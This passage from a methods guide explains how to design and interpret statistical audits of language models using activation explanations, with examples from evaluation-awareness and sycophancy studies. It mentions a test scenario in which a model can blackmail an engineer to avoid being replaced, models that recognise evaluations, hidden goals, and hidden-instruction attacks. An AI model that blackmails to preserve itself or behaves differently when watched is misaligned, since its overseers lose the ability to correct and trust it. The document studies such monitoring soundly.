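Twelve pairs are enough to test the software and the grader, but too few to estimate the variance well. If the differences were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their variance would run from 0.022 to 0.128. The number of pairs needed at K = 20 would then range from 18 to 101.

The real uncertainty is larger because so much depends on prompt 1. Without it, the variance of the differences falls from 0.0445 to 0.0097, the between-pair part falls from 0.0355 to 0.0009, and the formula gives only 8 pairs. A pilot could easily miss prompts like this one. If one prompt in twelve reacts as strongly as prompt 1, 35% of pilots with twelve pairs contain no such prompt. An auditor who relied on one of these pilots would run a study of 8 pairs, and half of those studies would contain no such prompt either.

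A safer plan uses a pessimistic value for the variance, such as the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. Here that is 0.070, which leads to about 55 pairs. An auditor who can easily get many inputs can run a pilot with more pairs and fewer explanations for each, since 60 pairs with four explanations per version use no more explanations than the original twelve pairs. If the prompts come from templates, the pilot should include whole templates, so that it captures the similarity between prompts from the same template.

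The auditor should set δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to rewrite a benchmark. The pilot's observed difference is too uncertain to use as δ.

### When a new input costs more than an explanation

Spreading explanations over as many inputs as possible is best only if new inputs are free. Let C be the cost of adding a pair, before any explanations, and c the cost of one more explanation of each version, including grading. The total cost is n(C + cK). Multiplying it by the variance removes n:

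(τ² + w/K)(C + cK) = τ²C + wc + τ²cK + wC/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √(w/τ² · C/c)

In the worked example, w/τ² is 5.1, so the best K is about 2.3 times the square root of the cost ratio. Drawing 20 explanations per version would be best if a new pair cost about 79 times as much as one more explanation of each version.

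The number of tokens needed for each explanation depends on the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 500 output tokens per activation, while the open verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues used write 130 on average. Generating one more explanation for each of the two versions therefore takes about 1,000 or 260 tokens, respectively. Computing the activation takes little compute by comparison, because the model reads the whole prompt in a single pass.

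The cost of a new pair varies more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of Claude's rewrites by hand. Suppose one more explanation of each version costs 3 cents (2.5 cents for 1,000 tokens at $25 per million, plus 0.5 cents for grading). Checking each new pair by hand might cost $1, while an automatic rewrite without a check might cost 1 cent. The costs below are for 80% power to detect a 10-point difference.

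| Explanations per version | Pairs needed | Cost with a hand check | Cost without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 170 | $175 | $6.80 |
| 4 | 63 | $71 | $8.19 |
| 13 | 39 | $54 | $15.60 |
| 20 | 35 | $56 | $21.35 |
| 50 | 31 | $78 | $46.81 |

With hand checks, the formula gives K = 13, but any K from 10 to 20 costs nearly the same, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Without hand checks, one explanation per version is cheapest.

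Long transcripts also make new inputs expensive. If the model under study has to write 5,000 tokens for each version of a scenario, a new pair takes 10,000 tokens. At equal token prices, the best K is about 7 if the verbalizer writes 500-token explanations and about 14 if it writes 130-token ones.

### When one explanation per input is too few

If a claim compares a single activation in each condition, there are no more inputs to add, so the sample size per condition is K, the number of explanations per activation. Detecting a difference between mention rates of 20% and 10% with 80% power takes about 196 explanations of each activation. Adding prompts also doesn't help at the positions before the user's prompt in the experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, because every prompt gives the same vector there. With their usual four explanations per vector, a word that the verbalizer mentions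 20% of the time is missing from all four in 41% of cases.

Rare concepts can require more explanations than there are inputs. On a collection of honest and lying transcripts, Torrielli and colleagues found that 1.0% of explanations for one model and 2.3% for another were about the behaviour they were looking for. To distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 1%, an auditor needs about 2,300 explanations per condition, even if the rates do not vary between inputs. With only 100 pairs, that means 23 explanations for each version in a pair. Any variation in the effect between pairs increases the number needed.

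For a transcript, the extra explanations should usually come from different token positions. Torrielli and colleagues studied attacks that hide an instruction inside a document, and found that explanations were 13 to 66 times more likely to be about the attack at positions inside the hidden instruction than at positions outside it. Twenty explanations of one position would therefore be a poor measure of the whole transcript, even if they measured that position well.

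Choosing positions by a rule can reduce the number of explanations an auditor needs. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranker on each token's place in the chat format, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the reply. In the ten combinations of model and dataset where relevant explanations were uncommon, 49% of the explanations at the eight positions it ranked highest were relevant, compared with 19% at random positions. If such a rule raised rates of 2% and 1% to 5% and 2.5%, the auditor would need about 900 explanations per condition instead of 2,300. The rule has to be the same in both conditions and developed on transcripts outside the comparison. The result applies only to the positions the rule selects.

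### Reporting a null result

A p-value above 5% can mean that the conditions hardly differ or that the study was too small to tell. A report should therefore include the smallest difference that the design had an 80% chance of finding, which is the sample-size formula solved for δ:

δ = 2.80 · √[(τ² + w/K) / n]

For the worked example, this gives 17 percentage points, or about 19 with the t distribution for twelve pairs. To show that the study does not rule out a large effect, the auditor could write: "Over twelve prompt pairs with 20 explanations per version, the mention rate was 10 points higher for benchmark wording (95% confidence interval −3.4 to 23.4, sign-flip p = 0.106). The design had at least 80% power only for differences of about 19 points or larger."

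Calculating power from the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value. A result just short of significance always has an observed power slightly below 50%.

A drop in a concept's mention rate is hard to detect when the rate is low to begin with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute some of their unclear results on realistic rewrites to sample size and to floor effects, which occur when a rate is already close to zero. If the original prompts have a mention rate of 4%, a rewrite can lower it by at most 4 points. A study that can reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more would probably miss even a rewrite that removed every mention. The smallest detectable difference also varies between concepts, so anyone reporting null results for several concepts needs to give it for each one.

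Claiming that two conditions are practically the same requires a different test, in which the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside bounds set in the plan, such as 5 points in either direction. With the variance from the worked example and K = 20, this test needs about 153 pairs for 80% power if the true difference is zero. With bounds of 10 points, it needs about 38.

### Checking power by simulation

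The formulas assume roughly normal averages and a simple test. A simulation can include skewed effects, grading errors and a correction for many concepts. *evalci* offers one with a setting for how strongly two models' results are linked, but its author describes that setting as only indicative. For explanations, a short program of the auditor's own is more informative:

1. Choose a distribution for the pairs' true rates x_A and x_B, with an average difference equal to the smallest one that matters.
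2. Draw rates for n pairs.
3. For each version, draw the number of mentions among K explanations from a binomial distribution with that version's rate.
4. Run the planned test on the n differences, with the planned threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Repeat the whole simulation with an average difference of zero. The share of significant results is now the false-positive rate, which should be close to 5% or below.

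```
hits = 0
repeat 5,000 times:
    for each of n pairs:
        draw true rates xA and xB
        a = binomial(K, xA) / K
        b = binomial(K, xB) / K
        d = a - b
    p = planned test on the n values of d
    if p <= threshold:
        hits = hits + 1
power = hits / 5,000
```

With 5,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. To account for grading errors, the auditor replaces each true rate x with x·Se + (1 − x)(1 − Sp) before drawing the mentions, where Se is the grader's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. If prompts share templates, the program first draws an effect for each template, then varies that effect from prompt to prompt.

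The choice of distribution in step 1 matters most. Using the pilot's observed shares as true rates counts the sampling noise twice, which makes the variance of the differences about 11% too large in the worked example. It also limits the simulation to the kinds of prompt in the pilot. The auditor should try at least two other distributions with the same average difference, such as one with a small difference on every prompt and one with a large difference on a tenth of the prompts. If the power is adequate only when the difference is spread across every prompt, the study needs more pairs.

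## What a reliable difference shows about the model

Suppose a larger study, with 150 prompt pairs, confirms the difference in the worked example with a tiny p-value. This would show that the verbalizer mentions being tested more often when it describes activations from benchmark-style prompts. The auditor probably wants to claim that the model under study represents those prompts as tests, but mention counts alone cannot support that stronger claim. The verbalizer could produce the same counts by repeating exam-like wording from the prompt or using a stock phrase.

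### The evaluation-awareness study

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they examined Claude Opus 4.6. From each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens of the model's responses, excluding tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software). They generated explanations of the activations at those tokens, and a language-model grader marked each explanation that showed awareness of an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if the grader marked at least one of its explanations. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. A separate grader checked whether the model openly mentioned being evaluated.

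Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare the flags with. Instead, they changed the situation in three ways that should make such a belief more or less likely, and checked whether the flags became more or less frequent as expected.

In one comparison, the researchers used transcripts from seven alignment evaluations, which test for harmful behaviour, and nine capability evaluations. Their controls came from real use: internal sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, random user traffic, and a harder set of user traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round safety rules. The method flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this 4% as a rough noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of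 those ten the model never openly mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's summary gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The researchers also used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt, and added it at every layer. On all six evaluations, adding the vectors raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting them lowered it. They also re-analysed nine alignment evaluations in which they had subtracted the vectors at increasing strengths. Six of the nine had almost no flags before steering. In the other three, flags became steadily rarer as the strength increased.

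The last manipulation was the realistic rewriting of prompts from eleven evaluations, which never raised the share of flagged transcripts.

The authors conclude only that the flags and the model's belief move in the same direction. A flag rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. The method visibly failed in one scenario, where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, because it flagged fewer transcripts than the grader that looked for open mentions. An open mention is a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, so 50 random tokens can easily miss it. But explanations of tokens right next to an open mention did not show awareness either. The authors leave explaining this to future work.

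### What the sample sizes allow

An exact 95% confidence interval for 2 flags in 50 transcripts runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so a 5% threshold does not reliably separate awareness from noise. If every evaluation also had 50 transcripts and a true flag rate of 4%, about five of the 16 would exceed 5% by chance. With a true rate of 8%, which is well inside the interval, about twelve would. Finding 10 of 16 evaluations above 5% is therefore weak evidence, and the argument depends on how high the individual rates are.

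The rates of 16% and 26% are both above the interval, but they are also uncertain, to a degree that depends on the number of transcripts used to calculate them. The table gives two-sided p-values from Fisher's test for a comparison with 2 of 50, assuming the transcripts are independent.

| Transcripts in the evaluation | Rate of 16% | Rate of 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
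| Unlimited | 0.02 | 0.00007 |

A Bonferroni correction for 16 evaluations sets the p-value threshold at 0.003. The SWE-bench rate meets this threshold if it comes from at least 100 independent transcripts, and narrowly misses it with 50. The rate for destructive coding cannot meet it with any number of transcripts, because the control group is too small. The claude.ai conversations may be a much stronger control, but that also depends on how many there are. No flags in 50 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and no flags in 500 with a rate of up to 0.7%.

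The number of distinct scenarios matters as much as the number of transcripts. If 100 transcripts are ten runs of each of ten scenarios, and flags have an intraclass correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, the design effect is 3.7, so the sample is equivalent to about 27 independent transcripts. SWE-bench problems from the same software project may also form clusters. A claim about evaluations in general would have to treat each of the 16 evaluations as a single observation, and there are only three kinds of control traffic to compare them with.

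The grader could also account for part of the difference. If it wrongly marked 3% of explanations, and its errors were independent, the any-of-50 rule would flag 78% of transcripts with no awareness in them. It flagged only 4% of the coding sessions, so its false-positive rate there must be about 0.1% or less. But explanations of benchmark transcripts contain more near misses, such as "Indian chemistry exam format", so the rate could be higher there, and 0.6% would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. The 186 hand-graded explanations are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.6%. However, some explanations of SWE-bench transcripts name the benchmark outright, and the grader is unlikely to have misjudged those.

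The other two manipulations compare each evaluation with itself, so they do not depend on the noise floor. If steering had no effect, all six orderings of the rates for adding the vector, subtracting it and leaving the model alone would be equally likely. Ignoring ties, the chance of the predicted order in all six evaluations would then be 1 in 46,656, so the result is strong evidence that steering with these particular vectors has an effect. For the rewrites, a sign test over evaluations gives a p-value of 0.001 if all eleven rates fell, 0.03 if six fell and five stayed equal, and 0.06 if only five fell.

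Rewriting the prompt changes its words, and the verbalizer might simply pick up those words. Steering leaves the prompt alone but adds the vectors at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so some of the extra mentions could describe the added vector, regardless of what the model would have represented without it.

### Wording echoed from the prompt

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call it text inversion when an answer paraphrases the text near an activation instead of reporting anything deeper. They expect it in activation oracles because most of an oracle's training is predicting nearby tokens.

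Researchers tested released oracles on three tasks where nearby text could not help, and the oracles performed at or close to chance on all three. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. Oracles also could not reliably recognise reasoning that defended an answer the model had changed to please the user, or identify the fact missing from a logic puzzle. They did better at explaining why a model had just abandoned a line of reasoning, but editing the earlier reasoning showed that their correct answers mostly restated nearby keywords.

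Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute part of this result. They found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any question. On a similar task about pleasing the user, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, but its internal preference for "Yes" over "No" was higher for a true case than for a false one in 83% of comparisons. The oracle had information that its written answers did not show, so an auditor who counted only those answers would have found no difference between the conditions.

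The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder gets no question, but it can also repeat text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations that quoted sentences from the prompt. An explanation cannot copy the whole context, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and training used activations from longer contexts. In the realism comparison, however, repeating even a small part of the prompt is enough to produce a difference. The original GPQA prompt has four lettered options, and a verbalizer that recovered only this format could easily go on to mention a benchmark.

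An explanation from the blackmail scenario is harder to dismiss as an echo, because it contains the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" and the model's own reasoning never expressed suspicion. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same capable model, so it could recover the outline of the plot from the activation and add the suspicion itself. The authors accept that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains, but they speculate that it has less opportunity to do so than a model reading the full transcript, because it receives only one activation.

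To control for text inversion, the auditor gives a language model the same prompts but not the activations, asks for descriptions in the same style, and grades them the same way. If the mention rates differ between the two sets as much as they did for the verbalizer's explanations, those explanations provide no evidence of anything beyond the text.

The choice of reader affects the result. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate with explanations of a few of its own activations than with the text. Qwen3-8B may therefore have hidden knowledge, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. A weak reader misses such clues, which makes a verbalizer seem to reveal more than it does.

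### Differences in topic and length

Two sets of transcripts can differ in many ways besides whether they are evaluations. The coding sessions are a reasonable control for SWE-bench, which also consists of coding, but a poor one for multiple-choice questions in Hausa. Each evaluation needs a control with similar tasks.

Response length affects the flag rate because of the any-of-50 rule. Suppose the model represents a test at 40 tokens of its response, and the explanations of those tokens always mention it. In a response of 400 tokens, 50 random tokens will almost certainly include one of the 40. In a response of 4,000 tokens, the chance is about 40%. Shorter responses alone could therefore raise the flag rate in one condition. The auditor can compare transcripts of similar length, or use the ordinary mention rate and report how it changes along the response.

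### False details and stock phrases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of ordinary text into claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

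The researchers also generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token appeared at earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Deleting a single true claim worsened the reconstructor's performance more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

These findings support counting a broad theme such as "being tested" over many tokens. But they concern claims about the text, which a grader can check against the text itself. Nobody has a comparable record for claims about what a model believes, and the authors do not extend their results to such claims.

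*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports two tests in which a language model used explanations to identify the true account of an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were accounts of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations can therefore be excellent evidence that two activations differ but poor evidence about any particular claim.

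*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) likewise scores usefulness and truth separately. It measures what a reader can predict from an explanation without the source text, then checks whether the source supports each claim. It notes that explanations can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge. A verbalizer trained on text about SWE-bench might connect any activation about a software bug with that benchmark.

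Subtracting one condition's rate from the other's removes the effect of a verbalizer's habit only if the habit is equally strong in both. A verbalizer may use stock phrases more often when an activation is unusual or hard to describe. If benchmark prompts produce such activations more often, the stock phrases will also be more common there, and the subtraction will remove only part of their effect.

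### Why agreement can be repeated error

An auditor might trust a mention more if it appears in most of the explanations of one activation. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with their secret-word oracles, measuring confidence as the share of twenty answers that matched the most common one. This was the most reliable of the methods they compared for free-text answers without labelled examples. A correct answer had a higher agreement rate than an incorrect one in 72 to 89% of comparisons, depending on the oracle. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was uninformative. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right.

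Bauer and colleagues used agreement between samples to filter an oracle's answers on a secret-word task. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained and accuracy rose to 94.3%, so about one in eighteen of the remaining answers was still wrong.

How far samples agree also depends on the sampling temperature. For the oracle built on Gemma-2-9B, Torrielli and colleagues found an average gap between agreement and accuracy of 61 percentage points at temperature 0.3 and 5 points at temperature 1.5. Accuracy stayed between 21 and 22%, so lowering the temperature made the answers more alike without making them more accurate. An agreement rate of 80% can be read as an 80% chance of being right only after someone has tuned the temperature on cases with known answers, and five labelled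 words were enough to do this for the secret words.

Sampling more explanations of one activation reduces only the sampling noise, because all the samples come from the same verbalizer and activation and so share any systematic error. The oracle that gave the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem would easily pass a test of whether its samples agree. Recurrence across tokens is somewhat better evidence because the activations differ, but a bias in the verbalizer would recur too.

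A concept's absence from every explanation can also mislead, because the concept may still be present in the activation. In 44 to 64% of the cases studied by Torrielli and colleagues, none of the twenty answers named the secret word. When the oracle instead scored a list of 20 candidate words, it ranked the right one first in about a quarter of these cases. Generic words such as "secret" had crowded it out of the answers.

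### Four controls, from cheap to expensive

The auditor first replaces the real activations with activations from unrelated prompts, or with none. For an oracle, this shows how much of an answer comes from the question and the oracle's own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues applied oracles to topics that Chinese models censor, they found that what the oracle already knew dominated its answers. They recommend a test without activations as a standard check. In the secret-word task, an oracle without activations gets the same input for all twenty words, so it can be right at most 5% of the time. Actual accuracy for free text at temperature 1 was 22 to 43%.

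An autoencoder's verbalizer has a fixed prompt, so its explanation must depend on the activation it receives. Swapping activations therefore tests little more than whether the files are matched correctly. A more useful test is to give the verbalizer an average activation and count how often it mentions the concept. If it does so in 9% of explanations, a 10% rate in version B probably mostly reflects the verbalizer's tendency to mention the concept whatever activation it receives.

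Mismatched activations also help in judging reconstruction quality. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the similarity between each reconstruction and the wrong activations, and calls the average the floor. If s is the similarity to the right activation, the adjusted score is:

(s − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a similarity of 0.85 and a floor of 0.60, the score is 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the score is much lower in one condition, the verbalizer may be guessing more often there. A high score does not prove that the explanations are true.

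**Matched prompts without the concept word.** The next control separates the concept being tested from the words and format that usually come with it. Heidari and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, one framed as a request for help and the other as an evaluation. Such pairs rule out many other differences, but the evaluation versions can mention a test explicitly, and a verbalizer might repeat that wording. The auditor should imply the purpose instead, for example by writing that a script will compare the answer with a key.

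Format needs its own control. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and moved benchmark formats onto other content. The probes largely followed the format rather than the purpose of the prompt. To separate the two, an auditor can write four versions of every prompt. Invented results might look like this:

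| Format | Purpose: a test | Purpose: the user's own work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 20% | 18% |
| Ordinary | 12% | 10% |

The original comparison between benchmark and ordinary prompts is 20% against 10%. Purpose has an effect of 2 points, the average of 20 − 18 and 12 − 10, and format has an effect of 8 points. The auditor calculates both effects for each prompt and tests them using the prompt as the unit of analysis.

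A large effect of format is compatible with awareness, because lettered options are a good reason to suspect a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. With a system prompt that reminded it of this role, the model added the symbol on 99.7% of questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Both are evaluations, but the model mostly flagged the one that looks like an exam. The fact that a prompt came from a benchmark therefore does not show that the model recognised it as a test.

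If the difference disappears with a second verbalizer, it may have come from the first one's training. Even verbalizers that differ only in their random seed can give different results. Bazzani and Mossing trained three verbalizers for each method and tested whether the explanations reveal that a model has made up a fact. The results varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare methods.

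Two verbalizers can also make the same mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the training with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they instruct to imagine what a language model is thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and another verbalizer trained on the same summaries would probably have the same biases. A verbalizer with different training data or a different design is a stronger check, and it should read the same layer if possible. In an experiment on a model with a hidden goal, verbalizers for an earlier layer mentioned the goal and those for a later layer did not, so failing to reproduce a finding at another layer is only weak evidence against it.

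The strongest control uses evidence other than the explanations. One option is to change the activation and observe the model's behaviour, which can connect the words in an explanation to what the model does in a way that counting mentions cannot. For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words in an explanation. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts and steered the model with the difference. The model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. In another case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then chose odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector.

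### Explanations compared with probes

A linear probe is the other common independent method. In a self-published independent audit, Sood used probes to check what two released verbalizers left out. He asked models survey questions with and without an influence, such as a claim that most people chose a certain option. To predict whether the influence had changed the answer, he applied a word-based classifier to one explanation per run and a probe to the activations those explanations described. He tested both on questions that were not in their training data.

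The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random run with a changed answer above one without. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Influence | Explanation | Model's answer alone | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A described person states a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Most people are said to have chosen an option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no more useful than the answer by itself, although the same kind of classifier could identify the model's answer from them with a score of at least 0.98. For the claim about most people, even a probe that used a single number from each activation scored 0.765, so the activations contained information that the explanations lacked.

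Sood then added a sentence to each explanation stating, truly or falsely, whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one. He suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this fact.

Sood stresses that the comparison does not show that probes are better monitors. He trained each probe with labels for exactly this question, whereas a verbalizer generates descriptions without a specified target. He also tested only smaller verbalizers. Because he generated just one explanation per run, without random sampling, he could not test whether mention rates over many explanations would do better. In one run, the text of the question predicted the outcome better than the explanation did (0.614 against 0.577).

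Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Explanations stopped improving on this task early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite earlier work in which several methods for reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting the effect of prompt edits. An explanation that mentions a hint is evidence that the model noticed it, but doesn't establish whether the hint changed the answer. The direct way to test that is to remove the hint and ask again.

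Probes can fail as well. The model trained by Donnelly and colleagues produces a symbol when it recognises an evaluation, which provides the correct answers that studies of evaluation awareness usually lack. The researchers tried ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. They built all of these on the original model so that none could learn what the symbol meant, and they applied them before the symbol appeared. None was reliably better than chance. They did not test natural language autoencoders.

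If a probe disagrees with the explanations, an auditor cannot assume that the probe is right. Agreement between them is persuasive only on prompts matched for format, because lettered options can affect both methods. If the difference holds on such prompts and steering changes the model's behaviour as predicted, the auditor can reasonably claim that the model represents and uses the concept. If only the explanations differ, the auditor should report only a difference in explanations.
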